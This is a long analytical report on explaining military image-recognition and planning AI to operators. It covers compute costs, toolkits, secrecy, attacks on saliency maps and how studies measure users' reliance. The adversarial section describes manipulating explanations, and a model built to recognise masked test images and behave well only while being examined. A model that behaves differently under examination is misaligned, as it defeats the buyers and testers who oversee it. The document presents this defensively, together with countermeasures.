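| Seconds to decide | State known limits beforehand; explain single outputs only on request or when a rule triggers it | Most outputs go unexplained, including some confident mistakes |
| A small or disconnected computer | Use cheaper methods, or explain at a ground station | Less detail, or dependence on a radio link |
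| A vendor's closed model | Query it with altered inputs | Hundreds or thousands of model runs per image |
| Radar, sonar or infrared data | Name features in a specialist's terms | Specialists must label examples |
| Secret sources | Show each user only what their clearance allows | Some users cannot check the evidence |
| An adversary | Test explanations under attack and restrict access to them | More testing, and less detail for legitimate users |

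### Several readers of one answer

In *User-intuitive Explanations for Increasing the Transparency of Autonomous Agents*, Stramandinoli, Israelsen and colleagues at Raytheon Technologies advise designers to decide who wants the explanation, which question it should answer, and when the user needs it. They worked on automatic target recognition, in which software flags possible targets in feeds from satellites, aircraft and ground sensors, and an analyst decides which to nominate. The analyst needs a local explanation while checking the flagged object.

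A commander deciding whether to deploy the system needs a global explanation, such as a statement that it misses vehicles in heavy dust. A heat map of one lorry is of little use for that decision. A tester needs to compare explanations of many failures to find out what they have in common. After an accident, an investigator needs to reconstruct what the system received, what it reported and what the operator saw.

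Keeping everything for an investigator takes a lot of storage. Uncompressed colour video of 640 × 640 pixels at 35 frames a second fills about 155 gigabytes an hour. A system can store less by keeping the frame, the model version and the settings for each output that somebody acted on, and generating further explanations later. This works only if the organisation also keeps the old model, because a newer version may behave differently. The interface should also save the explanation the operator saw, since a better one produced months later could not have influenced her decision.

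### Seconds to decide

The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence (TAID)* (2025) describes a fictional drone operator defending a position against armoured personnel carriers. Jamming may cut her link to the drone at any moment. If she has enabled the autonomous mode and confirmed a target, the drone can finish the attack without her, but dust and the vehicles' speed may make it lose track of the target. She enables the mode, and the video cuts out when the drone is several hundred metres from the target. She can no longer abort the attack, so an explanation could only have helped her before the video cut out.

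The agency's working group concludes that she needed an estimate of how well the drone could track and hit the target in those conditions, presented without overloading or distracting her. The estimate has to come from tests done long before the flight, in dust and at different speeds, and the interface then reduces it to a line or a coloured mark. The tests may not match the battlefield, and a story cannot show that the estimate would improve anyone's decision. The story does show why she needs the explanation before she commits the drone.

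Feldman, Dant and Dreany (2024) propose in *War Elephants* that, in combat at machine speed, specialist operators watch for patterns in the behaviour of autonomous weapons, much as a handler watches an elephant. Their interface would have to show when a group of drones begins to behave oddly, rather than explain every target. The argument rests mainly on historical analogy. An operator who sees only patterns may also not notice a single wrong target in time.

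Surveillance allows more time than an attack does. Al-Omari, Alyousef and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Defense AI*, describe Digital Shield, a system that detects tanks, trenches, warships and nine other classes of object in aerial images. Its detector, a large version of the widely used YOLOv8 network, runs continuously at 35 frames a second on a powerful graphics processor at a ground station. The system produces an explanation only in three cases:

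- The detector reports a high-priority class, such as a tank or artillery.
- Its confidence falls in an uncertain range, such as 0.4 to 0.6.
- The operator asks for one.

The explanations use SHAP to share out the detector's confidence among regions of the image. The share of region *i* is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

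where *F* is the set of all regions, *S* is a set of regions left visible, and *f* is the detector's confidence when it sees only those. The formula averages how much region *i* adds over every order in which the regions could be uncovered. Suppose an image has two regions, a turret and a shadow, and the confidence that it contains a tank is 0.1 with both hidden, 0.7 with the turret alone, 0.3 with the shadow alone and 0.8 with both. The turret adds 0.6 if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes second, so its share is 0.55. The shadow's share is 0.15. Al-Omari and colleagues note that detectors often mistake shadows for trucks in bright desert, and an operator who saw most of the credit go to a shadow could dismiss the alert.

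Twenty regions give 1,048,576 combinations. At the detection speed of 35 frames a second, processing them all would take more than eight hours, so practical programs use a sample. Al-Omari and colleagues call SHAP comparatively lightweight and rate its suitability for real-time use as high, but they do not report how long one explanation takes.

A related method, random masking, repeatedly covers different parts of the image. OpenTeams' *XAITK Tutorial* warns that a reasonable map may need 1,000 or more masks, each requiring its own run of the model. At 35 runs a second, 1,000 masked copies take about 29 seconds if the computer processes them one by one. A vehicle moving at 60 kilometres an hour covers nearly 480 metres in that time, so the operator would receive an explanation based on its earlier position. Processing copies in batches may shorten the wait, and eight identical processors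 sharing the work evenly could cut it to about 3.6 seconds.

Explaining on demand is therefore sensible, but the triggers leave gaps. If the detector labels a civilian lorry a military truck with a confidence of 0.9, it may not set off either automatic trigger, because the confidence is outside the uncertain range and trucks are not among the examples of high-priority classes. An object that the detector misses cannot set off either trigger. In a battle, where tanks may be in view all the time, the class trigger would fire too often. One minute of video contains 2,100 frames, and explaining each with 1,000 masks would take nearly 17 hours. A practical version would explain each tank only when it first appears or when the detector changes its classification.

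Al-Omari and colleagues did not test Digital Shield with operators, so their claims that its explanations help people reject false alarms and avoid firing on friendly vehicles are predictions.

### Small and disconnected computers

Digital Shield's speed depends on an Nvidia RTX A6000, a workstation graphics processor. Al-Omari and colleagues call 35 frames a second an upper bound and say that a drone version would need compression. If a drone's processor could run the model five times a second, the 1,000 masks would take 200 seconds and occupy the processor while it was also needed for detection.

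The usual form of compression is quantisation, which stores a network's numbers with less precision, for example as one of 256 levels. This saves power and time, but Al-Omari and colleagues point out that it may change the credit an explanation assigns to each region, even if the detections stay the same. Explanations checked on the workstation therefore need checking again on the compressed model. Al-Omari and colleagues have not yet done this.

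The alternative is to leave the explanation to a larger computer elsewhere. In an August 2026 interview with Federal News Network, Ian Kalin, the chief executive of TurbineOne, estimated that about 80% of national security professionals could not use AI tools hosted in the cloud. His company sells software that works offline, so the figure is a vendor's claim, but relying on a connection is a real problem wherever an enemy jams signals or can locate a transmitter. For such places, designers could run the computationally heavy analysis beforehand and load the results onto the device as a short list of known weaknesses. The operator would still have the list after losing the connection, but could not ask about an object nobody had foreseen.

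### Opening the model or only querying it

Black-box methods only query a model, whereas white-box methods, such as Grad-CAM, need access to its internals but are usually much faster. Grad-CAM needs one forward and one backward pass, so it could keep up with an operator's requests when a black-box method that runs the model on a thousand masked copies of an image could not.

Stramandinoli and colleagues wanted black-box explanation methods for target recognition. The recognition algorithms may come from several vendors, some of the algorithms may be proprietary, and agencies will keep replacing them. An explanation interface that only queries the model can stay the same when the model changes.

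| Method | Access needed | Work per explanation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Internals | One run forward and one pass back | Coarse, and may credit the wrong region |
| Random masking | Queries | Hundreds or thousands of runs | Slow, and noisy for small objects |
| LIME, which fits a simple weighted sum to the model's answers on altered copies | Queries | Many runs | Approximate, and can be unstable |
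| SHAP, general version | Queries | Many runs | Exact calculation is impractical for many regions |
| A stand-in network trained to copy the model | Queries for training, then the stand-in's own internals | Fast after training | Explains the stand-in |

In an attempt to explain a black-box model as quickly as white-box methods allow, Stramandinoli and colleagues built a prototype that trains a stand-in network on the inputs and outputs of the vendor's model, then applies Grad-CAM to the stand-in. The resulting map is a faithful explanation of the vendor's model only if both networks reach the same answers in the same way.

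*Xaitk-Saliency* (Hu, Tunison et al., 2023) compared two detectors trained on VisDrone, a collection of about 10,000 drone images. Both found much the same objects in the sample images, with high confidence. But when the researchers masked parts of the images, one detector appeared to recognise pedestrians by the head and feet, and the other by the torso. A stand-in for a vendor's model could likewise copy its detections but rely on different parts of the target. It would therefore be prudent to spot-check the stand-in's saliency maps by masking parts of some images and running them through the vendor's model.

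### XAITK, a toolkit for testers

Hu and colleagues used xaitk-saliency for their comparison. It is the part of the Explainable AI Toolkit (XAITK) that produces saliency maps. Their company, Kitware, developed it with funding from DARPA and the US Air Force, and anyone can use or modify it. The software first alters the image many times with masks, then combines the model's responses into a map. These steps are separate, so a user can change the masks without changing how the responses are combined.

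In simplified form, the score for a patch is the detector's average confidence when the patch is visible minus its average confidence when the patch is hidden. If an aircraft's wing is visible in three masked copies of an image, with confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and hidden in three others, with confidences of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, its score is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. A score near zero means the patch made little difference, and a negative score means it lowered the detector's confidence.

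Six copies would be far too few in practice, because other parts of the aircraft also appear and disappear at random. OpenTeams illustrates this with a person in a street scene. The map is noisy with 200 masks, but with 1,000 it shows more precisely that the face, arms and one foot matter most. Noise in random samples ordinarily falls with the square root of the sample size, so five times as many masks should reduce it by a factor of about 2.2. Objects that are small relative to the image need more masks, which is a drawback for aerial surveillance.

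OpenTeams advises running XAITK on only a few interesting images, such as those on which two models disagree or an attack has succeeded, because the saliency maps are slow to make and a person has to interpret them. This approach suits a tester better than an operator. xaitk-saliency's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists data scientists, researchers and software engineers as the toolkit's audience.

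Hu and colleagues give testers a good reason to want the maps. They imagine two aircraft detectors with similar test scores, one that has learned to recognise wings and engines and another that has learned to recognise the aircraft's shadow. The second will fail under cloud, and its test score won't reveal this if the test images were also taken in sunshine. A map that highlights the shadow would reveal the problem. This example is hypothetical, though, and the VisDrone comparison showed that detectors can differ in what they use but did not establish that the maps predict which one will fail in new conditions. Hu and colleagues call that an open research question.

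After DARPA's programme, XAITK moved into the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), a programme through which the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) supplies software for testing AI. Kitware (2024) announced a $2.2 million contract for the second phase on 7 November 2024, and Kitware's *CDAO JATIC* gives its length as one year. The contract also covered the Natural Robustness Toolkit, which simulates the effects of sensors and conditions on images. Kitware was exploring how to combine the two toolkits so that a saliency map could help explain why a model failed on a degraded image.

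The 2023 version had only black-box methods, but CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024), a briefing on test tools, says the toolkit also has white-box methods. DepScope's *xaitk-saliency*, an automated software index, lists version 0.14.2 and a last update on 10 February 2026. It scores the package 20 out of 25 for maintenance and 0 out of 20 for popularity, which weakly suggests that few people use it. The Pentagon placed CDAO, the toolkit's sponsor, under its research and engineering office in 2025. Some analysts feared this would bury CDAO's work, according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), but Andrew Mapes, a senior CDAO official, told the outlet that the change let the office move faster.

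An investigator who wants to reproduce an XAITK map needs the number of masks, their size, their fill colour and the random seed. OpenTeams warns that generating masks on several processor threads can produce slightly different results even with the same settings. An organisation that may have to defend a decision should therefore save the map itself.

### Images that lay viewers cannot read

Anybody can understand a highlight around a tennis racket, but on a radar, sonar or infrared image, a highlight shows an untrained viewer only where the evidence is, not what it is. On a radar image, it may surround a few bright dots where metal corners reflected the beam, and on a sonar display it may surround a faint line that represents a steady tone from machinery. An infrared image looks more familiar, but its brightness shows heat, so a vehicle with a cold engine can almost disappear.

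Stramandinoli and colleagues argue that analysts prefer explanations in terms of concepts they already reason with. One method they review, TCAV, measures how much a chosen concept contributes to an answer. For a concept such as swept wings, specialists collect examples that show it and examples that don't. The program records the network's internal numbers for both sets and finds the direction that separates them. It then measures whether shifting the numbers in that direction raises the network's score for "fighter". For sonar, the concept might be a regular set of tones from a rotating propeller.

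This takes specialists' time and access to the model's internals, and the method cannot find a concept that nobody has labelled. Aircraft are a relatively easy case. The RarePlanes dataset, which Stramandinoli and colleagues used, has 14,700 hand-annotated aircraft in satellite images, with labels that include the number of engines, the type of wing and the number of tail fins. Few sonar recordings are likely to have comparable labels. Another method, ACE, groups similar image segments automatically, but a specialist still has to judge whether each group means anything.

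Masks must also suit the sensor. OpenTeams recommends filling them with the average grey of the dataset, because a black patch on a dark background hides nothing and a white one may resemble the target. In an infrared image that shows heat as white, a white patch could look like a hot engine. Radar images are grainy throughout, so even an average grey patch would look unlike anything the sensor records, and the detector might respond to the patch rather than to the object's absence. A fill with realistic texture would be better, but someone who understands the sensor has to make it.

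### Secret sources

Some explanations reveal where information came from. EQUAS's designers planned to support an answer with similar cases from the training data. If one of those cases were a picture from a secret satellite, showing it would reveal how sharp the satellite's camera is and where it had been pointed. A sentence that mentions an intercepted radio message would likewise reveal how the information was obtained.

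An explanation interface can attach a security classification to each piece of evidence and build the explanation only from what the user is allowed to see. An analyst with full clearance might get the satellite image, while a soldier gets the location, the type of object and a statement of confidence. The interface could also replace the real image with a synthetic one, but this would make the explanation less faithful because the synthetic image would illustrate the answer without being the evidence behind it.

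The soldier has to take the conclusion on trust, so the interface should at least indicate that it has withheld something. Even that can reveal too much when the existence of a source is secret. In that case, it may be safer to give no reasons and have a cleared analyst check the answer before it goes out. These measures follow ordinary practice for handling classified material, but their effect on users' reliance on the system would need testing.

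### A familiar format can still be hard to read

*Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (Kott, Budd and colleagues, 2016) reports an experience that casts doubt on the intuitive idea that military users should receive explanations in formats they already know. The paper describes CADET, a planning aid for the US Army whose development began under contracts from the late 1990s. CADET expanded a commander's outline of an operation into a schedule of up to 500 detailed actions, including the enemy's likely reactions, in about 20 seconds on a laptop.

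CADET presented the result as a synchronisation matrix, a table in which army staffs record plans, with time periods across the top and functions such as manoeuvre, intelligence and logistics down the side. Users could click on a cell to see which unit would act and where. They had some difficulty understanding the matrix, despite its conventional layout. Kott and colleagues suggest that it works much better as shorthand for one's own thinking than as a way to present someone else's. A staff officer who has argued over a plan for hours can recall the reasons from a few words in a cell, but a reader of CADET's matrix has no such discussion to remember.

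They report no measurements of the difficulty, and another possible cause is that CADET's matrices were unusually large and detailed. In a separate test, nine officers graded plans without knowing whether people or CADET had produced them, and some strongly disliked the more detailed ones. Those officers could not have been reacting to knowing that a machine wrote the plans, so the amount of detail was probably at least part of the problem.

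CADET used rules written by people rather than a deep network, but even a program with readable rules can produce a plan that its users cannot follow. Its designers chose simple scheduling rules partly because users found the results easier to understand, even though these rules could not guarantee the best plan. When a plan broke a constraint, for example by needing more supplies than were available, CADET still completed it and highlighted the problem, so that an officer could see the whole plan and decide whether to accept the risk.

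Users could also watch the plan grow by about ten tasks at a time. Most did so only a few times, then became confident in the system and went straight to the finished plan. This is a reasonable way to learn what a system does, but users may stop looking at explanations after a few good experiences and then miss an unfamiliar fault in a later plan. An interface could show the steps again when conditions differ from those in which the user became confident.

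### An adversary

An enemy can try to manipulate the detector, the explanation or both. The crudest method is to use a decoy. If a detector identifies an inflatable tank as a real one and the saliency map highlights its turret, the explanation is faithful and convincing, but the target is fake. Al-Omari and colleagues expect their maps to expose camouflage and distractions by showing that the detector relied on irrelevant background. That cannot work when the deception copies the relevant parts. A second sensor, such as a thermal camera, is a better defence because an inflatable tank may not have a hot engine.

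A subtler attack changes the explanation without changing the answer. Suppose a detector's confidence is the larger of two readings, 0.80 from the turret and 0.79 from the tracks. A gradient method gives the turret all the credit, because a very small change in the tracks reading would not affect the confidence. If an attacker alters the image so that the readings become 0.79 and 0.80, the confidence is still 0.80, but all the credit moves to the tracks. Deep networks contain many switches of this kind, which an attacker could in principle use to move a highlight from a suspicious region to a plausible one. The example does not show how difficult this would be against a real detector that views the scene through a camera.

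Masking many random combinations resists this trick. If hiding a part reduces its reading to zero and each part is hidden half the time, the turret scores about 0.41 and the tracks about 0.40, and the attack only swaps the two scores. A system could therefore check a fast gradient map against a slow masked one before an important decision, if 29 seconds are available. Masking can also be fooled, because copies covered in grey blocks do not look like real images, and a dishonest supplier could build a model that recognises them and behaves well only while being examined. Buyers can reduce that risk by demanding access to the model's internals during acceptance tests, or by altering images in more natural ways.

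Explanations can also give away information about the model. A simple detector might compute its score as 3*a* − 2*b* + 0.5*c*, where *a*, *b* and *c* are measurements from the image. Someone who sees only scores needs three well-chosen queries to work out the weights, whereas one gradient explanation reveals all three. A deep network has no single set of weights on its inputs, so one explanation reveals much less, but still more than a score alone. An enemy may not even need to copy the model, because a map showing that a detector finds people by their heads and feet already suggests what to cover.

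The available defences are to limit who can request explanations and how many they can request, to log the requests, and to show a coarse region instead of exact values. A coarse region is also less useful to the operator, so an agency might give full detail to testers on a secure network and show only the coarse region on a device that the enemy could capture.

These attacks and defences need testing on military systems. Al-Omari and colleagues leave resistance to attack for later work. Hu and colleagues warn that saliency maps can mislead, but don't consider that someone might mislead users with them on purpose.

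The defender can use the same methods to find a model's weak points first. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Explainability for Vulnerability Identification in AI systems* (2022) invited researchers to test whether explanation methods could identify the parts of an input where a vision model is vulnerable. The ministry hoped to turn the findings into rules that would protect a system from malicious or accidental data. It wanted at least some of the tests to use physical cameras and a commercial robot, with proper controls, and was particularly interested in methods that run in real time. The document describes the work the ministry wanted by March 2023 and contains no findings. It required researchers to publish all their work in open-access journals, which an enemy could also read, but allowed them to study open-source models, whose weaknesses may differ from those of the systems in service.

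## How can one tell whether an explanation works?

A trial of Digital Shield with real operators might find that they like its highlights, trust the detector more and can predict some of its mistakes, but make no better decisions. These are four separate results, and a developer who has measured one can easily claim to have shown another. DARPA's evaluation plan, which Gunning and Aha describe, distinguished between them. It also ruled out evaluating explanations with software alone, on the grounds that an explanation is effective only if it helps people.

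| Question | How researchers measure it | What the result cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Do users like the explanation? | Ratings of its clarity, completeness and usefulness | Whether it is true or helps anybody |
| Do users trust the system? | Questionnaires, or how often users agree with its advice | Whether the system deserves the trust |
| Can users predict the system? | Users forecast its outputs or mistakes on new cases | Whether they apply that knowledge when they decide |
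| Do users decide better? | Accuracy and speed, with and without explanations | Whether they weighed the advice or just followed it |

Ratings are the easiest of these to collect and the easiest to get a good result from. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) found that many evaluations asked little more than whether participants thought a method was explainable, or compared it with an obviously worse one. People may also prefer the less useful kind of explanation. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which participants often found highlighted features easier to use but were more accurate when they saw similar examples.

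Trust is an attitude and reliance is behaviour, so one can occur without the other. A sonar watchkeeper may distrust a classifier but follow it because she has nothing better, and an analyst may trust a system mainly because it tends to agree with her. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, the correlation between how much people said they relied on a system and how often they took its advice was 0.425, so their answers accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often they took it.

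Explanations seem to increase trust a little. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.174 to 0.218. They call this "moderate" in their abstract and "weak" in their results, but "weak" is more accurate because a correlation of that size accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust. The studies also differed far more than chance would explain, so the average may be a poor guide to any particular system. Even a strong correlation would not necessarily show that explanations help users, since an explanation that made people trust right and wrong answers equally would also produce one.

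Asking people to predict the AI's answers comes closer to testing what DARPA meant by a mental model. Casolin and colleagues did this by showing people the explanations for four new bird photographs and asking which species the AI would name. Explanations that included similar examples appeared to improve these predictions, but they were also associated with greater acceptance of the AI's wrong advice. One reason may be that people can predict an answer without recognising that it is wrong. An analyst who knows that the system will answer "yes" to her question about the roof still has to work out whether that answer is correct.

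The quality of decisions matters most to a mission, but accuracy can rise simply because people copy the system. If an analyst is right in 60% of cases and the system in 80%, she gains 20 percentage points by copying every answer, including every mistake. A stricter test is complementary team performance, which requires the person and the system together to do better than either would alone. In Casolin and colleagues' study, every group passed this test on average, including the group that received advice without explanations. When the researchers separated participants by ability, only the more able participants who had received no explanations passed, and the statistical support for that was weak.

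### Two measures of appropriate reliance

A user's final answer doesn't show what they would have decided without the system. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues therefore record each user's judgement both before and after the user sees the advice. They then calculate two proportions from the cases in which either the first judgement or the advice is correct, but not both.

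Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of the user's initial errors that correct advice repairs:

$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{wrong at first, correct advice, right at the end}}{\text{wrong at first, correct advice}}$$

Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of correct initial judgements that survive wrong advice:

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{right at first, wrong advice, right at the end}}{\text{right at first, wrong advice}}$$

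Relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR) both range from 0 to 1. A user who accepts all advice has an RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, while one who ignores all advice has an RAIR of 0 and an RSR of 1. Only a user who can tell good advice from bad scores 1 on both, so measuring appropriate reliance requires both.

The formulas leave out every case in which the user and the system agree from the start. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains that if the user's first judgement already matches the advice, nobody can infer whether the user relied on it. The omission is sensible, but it excludes some useful corrections. Suppose the analyst and the system both mistake a decoy for a tank, and the explanation makes her look again and change her mind. Neither measure would record this, although it would be among the most valuable things an explanation could do.

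Researchers also have to choose whether to pool all cases or average each person's score. In an example from Casolin and colleagues, one participant makes a single initial error and rejects the correct advice, while another makes two errors and accepts the correct advice both times. Pooling the cases gives an RAIR of 2/3, but averaging the two people's scores (0 and 1) gives 1/2. Pooling gives more weight to people who make more initial errors, so a few weak participants can change the result. Casolin and colleagues averaged by person. Some people had no relevant cases and therefore a score of 0/0, which Casolin and colleagues counted as 50%.

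Older studies record only the final decision. They count a user as over-relying whenever she accepts wrong advice, even if she would have made the same mistake alone. Of the 22 studies reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), ten took this approach, ten used Schemmer and colleagues' measures, and two used a related scheme based on how strongly the technology dominates the user's decision. The field therefore has no agreed measure, and two studies that both report "appropriate reliance" may have measured different things.

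A single combined score is also risky because it can rise when people simply follow more advice and most of the advice is right. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) describes an experiment with advice based on several kinds of data. Explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the system gave one combined recommendation, and by 3.8 points when it gave separate recommendations. In one comparison, people overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The paper therefore warns against taking the gain as evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

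### When one measure rises and the other falls

Casolin and colleagues' main experiment shows why both measures are worth reporting. They asked 274 people to identify the birds in 12 photographs, with advice from an AI that was right about seven of them. Some participants received only the advice, while others also saw highlighted features, similar training images, or both.

| | Advice alone | Advice with similar images |
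|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before advice | 59.7% | 58.1% |
| Accuracy after advice | 66.9% | 65.4% |
| RAIR | 41.1% | 49.0% |
| RSR | 88.8% | 79.3% |

Accuracy rose by about seven points in both groups and so showed no effect of the similar images, but the reliance measures suggest that the images changed the kind of mistake people made. Participants who saw them corrected more of their own errors but also abandoned more correct judgements to follow wrong advice. The increase in corrections could be due to chance, whereas the increase in following wrong advice was statistically significant for explanations that contained examples. Schemmer and colleagues had found that highlighted features, by contrast, raised RAIR without significantly changing RSR.

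To see what such a change would mean for a mission, imagine an analyst who searches images for missile launchers. In each of 100 images, she misses a launcher that the system correctly identifies. In each of another 100, she correctly identifies a civilian lorry that the system mistakes for a launcher. Suppose explanations affect her as they affected the bird-watchers, with the percentages rounded.

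| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers still missed | 59 | 51 |
| Lorries reported as launchers | 11 | 21 |
| Total errors | 70 | 72 |
| Total cost if a missed launcher is five times as costly as a false report | 306 | 276 |
| Total cost if a false report is five times as costly as a missed launcher | 114 | 156 |

She finds eight more launchers but also wrongly reports ten more lorries. If a report only sends a drone to take a closer look, missing a launcher is probably the worse mistake, and the explanations are useful. If a report can lead directly to a strike, the explanations make matters worse. With these numbers, they do more good than harm when missing a launcher is more than 1.25 times as bad as making a false report.

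The threshold also depends on how often each situation arises. If the system raised false alarms over 400 lorries instead of 100, the analyst would wrongly report 40 more of them, and a missed launcher would have to be more than five times as harmful as a false report. Researchers can measure RAIR and RSR in a laboratory, but the people who plan the mission have to supply the frequencies and the relative harm of each error. They should settle these before the trial, because anyone who decides afterwards how harmful each error is can make either version of the interface look better.

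### How DARPA judged its user studies

DARPA originally planned to have its research teams tackle common problems in the second phase of the programme but, according to Gunning and colleagues, soon decided that it would learn more from a variety of approaches in different fields. As a result, the Naval Research Laboratory, the independent evaluator, could not directly compare the results of the teams' studies. For example, one team improved people's answers about photographs, while another helped people understand a simulated drone.

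The laboratory's team, led by Eric Vorm, therefore developed the Explanation Scoring System. Despite its name, it scored the design of user studies, not the explanations. Evaluators used it to assess whether each study's methods were appropriate and robust across eight elements: the task, the domain, the explanations, the interface, the users, the hypothesis, the data collection and the analysis. A study of a tool for image analysts could lose credibility on several of these, for example if the researchers recruited students, gave them holiday photographs, or chose the hypothesis after seeing the data.

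A study scored well if it could produce a credible result, whether or not that result favoured the explanation. This was a sensible way to manage such varied work, but a military buyer could not use the scores to choose an interface.

About 12,700 people took part in the programme's studies. Researchers guided around 1,900 of them, in person or by video call. The other 10,800, or 85%, worked alone, many on crowdsourcing sites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, which pays people small sums for short online tasks. Unsupervised studies are a cheap way to recruit enough people to detect small effects, but a supervisor can notice that a participant has misunderstood a heat map or is clicking at random. Because the tasks and explanations differed, the total does not amount to one experiment with 12,700 participants.

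### Why a study needs bad explanations

Gunning and Aha list four conditions for the programme's first round of experiments. Participants would use the system with full explanations, partial explanations or none, or would use a different system that could not produce explanations. Comparing full with partial explanations can show which component helps. However, none of the conditions includes deliberately wrong explanations, which would serve the same purpose as a placebo in a medical trial. Without them, a researcher cannot tell whether people benefit from the content of an explanation or just from having one. An overlay, for example, might make people look at the picture for longer or make the system seem more professional, regardless of what it highlights.

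Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, ran a trial with such a control. They asked 1,058 crowd workers to guess people's ages from photographs of their faces. Most groups also saw the guess of a deep network that was about as good at the task as people are. Some groups saw one of three kinds of saliency map as well:

- Good maps came from the network that made the guess, and mostly marked the eyes and the lines on the face.
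- Spurious maps came from a second network, which the researchers had trained on pictures whose background brightness depended on the person's age. These maps often marked the background as well as the face.
- Random maps marked patches near the edge of the picture, whatever the picture contained.

Every group that received a guess received it from the same good network, so only the explanations differed.

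| What participants saw | Average error in years |
|---|---|
| Photograph only | 10.0 |
| Photograph and the network's guess | 8.4 |
| The same, with a good map | 8.0 |
| The same, with a spurious map | 8.5 |
| The same, with a random map | 8.7 |

If Chu and colleagues had compared only the first group with the group that saw good maps, they would have found an improvement of two years and might have credited the maps, although most of the improvement came from the guess. The differences between the groups that received a guess were in the expected order but were not statistically significant. The trial had a 93% chance of detecting a difference of one year, so a large benefit from the maps is unlikely, but a small one is possible.

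The maps also had no significant effect on trust, even when the network's guess was poor. Chu and colleagues measured trust as the distance between the participant's guess and the network's. Participants rated how understandable and reasonable the explanations were at 5.37 out of 7 for good maps and 4.71 for random ones, so with a satisfaction survey alone, patches that had nothing to do with the face would have seemed passable as explanations. Some participants noticed that the maps were odd but followed the network anyway because the ages seemed about right.

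Participants could reasonably ignore a bad map, because the guesses came from a good network and ignoring the map usually did no harm. A harder test would pair the spurious maps with the guesses of the flawed network that produced them, to see whether users caught the flaw. An agency would want that test before it relied on saliency maps to expose a flawed detector. The participants had also received only a short guide to reading the maps, though Chu and colleagues note that in earlier work on another task, training had not improved performance when people could also see the model's predictions.

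Other changes to the display did as well as the good maps. People had an average error of 8.0 years when the network was presented as a teammate called Pat, and the same average error when it gave a range, wider when it was less certain, instead of a single guess. Another group, who guessed before seeing the network's guess and then revised their own, had an error of 8.5 years. Asking for two judgements, as the RAIR and RSR measures require, therefore made little difference to accuracy in this task. Asking for a second judgement might matter more to an operator who has only seconds to decide.

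Later reviews suggest that the disappointing result extends beyond faces. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) concluded from earlier studies that explanations that highlight important features rarely lead to appropriate reliance. Raees and Papangelis likewise list highlighted features and similar examples among the methods that had no effect on appropriate reliance.

### A highlight on the target is not enough

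Developers often avoid the expense of a user study by checking whether a saliency map matches an outline that a person has drawn around the object. The usual score is the area shared by the highlighted region and the outline, divided by the total area they cover. If the outline of a tank contains 100 cells, a map that marks exactly those cells scores 1, while a map that marks 60 of them and 40 cells of the surrounding ground scores 60/140, or 0.43.

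The map with the lower score may be more useful. For example, the neat map might always mark the tank-shaped object, whether the detector is right or wrong, while the untidy one shifts to the background when the detector is about to make a mistake. Only the untidy map would then warn the operator, because the neat one shows her only where the object is, which she can probably see for herself. Zhang and colleagues found with multimodal models that a well-placed highlight can accompany a wrong answer.

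A high score does not prove that a map is faithful. A separate program that outlined every vehicle would score well but reveal nothing about the detector. If a detector recognises aircraft by their shadows, a faithful map will mark the shadow and score close to zero, so a developer who chose the method with the best score would reject the map that exposed the fault.

In Chu and colleagues' trial, the good maps concentrated on the face and the random maps avoided it, so the two would have scored very differently against an outline of the face. Yet people did not perform significantly differently with them. Overlap is still a reasonable test of a program whose job is to find the object, but whether the map helps a person is a separate question. When Suh and colleagues counted how many papers had tested their explanations on people, they did not count a comparison with human annotations as such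 a test.

### Few researchers test explanations on people

Suh and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a defence research centre, searched a large database for papers on explainable AI from the past decade and found 18,254. Only 253 mentioned some form of human testing in the title or abstract. The researchers read those, set aside 16 as off topic, and found that 128 had tested an explanation on people. That is 0.7% of the total, and it is the basis for the figure in their paper's title.

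The true share is almost certainly higher, because the search looked for phrases such as "user evaluation" and "human experiment" but not "user study", a very common term, and nobody read the other 18,001 papers. Suh and colleagues argue that even if their count were too low by a factor of ten, only 7% of papers would have tested their claims on people. They also cite an earlier survey of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, in which one in five involved users. The exact share is uncertain, but on either figure most methods reach a military developer without evidence that they help anyone.

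Of the 237 relevant papers that mentioned human testing, 109 had not done any. Among the 128 that had, 13 did not report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. The 22 better studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had about 309 participants on average, but 20 used novices or crowd workers, and seven simulated the AI instead of building one.

Novices differ from operators in motivation as well as skill. Casolin and colleagues describe five earlier experiments which suggest that people check an explanation when it is easy to understand and when a correct answer is worth enough to them. Their own crowd workers earned a bonus of five US cents for each correct final answer. An analyst whose report could lead to an air strike has far more reason to check but may have far less time, so her RSR could be higher or lower than a crowd worker's.

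## Do explanations help people foresee a question-answering system's errors?

An analyst who asks a system whether there is a thatched roof by the river needs some idea of when its answer is likely to be wrong. Researchers test how well people can predict this by showing them a picture and a question and asking whether the system will answer correctly. People get better with practice, but the two main experiments gave different results on whether explanations also help. In one, three kinds of explanation made no significant difference. In the other, explanations helped people foresee wrong answers but had no significant effect when the system was right.

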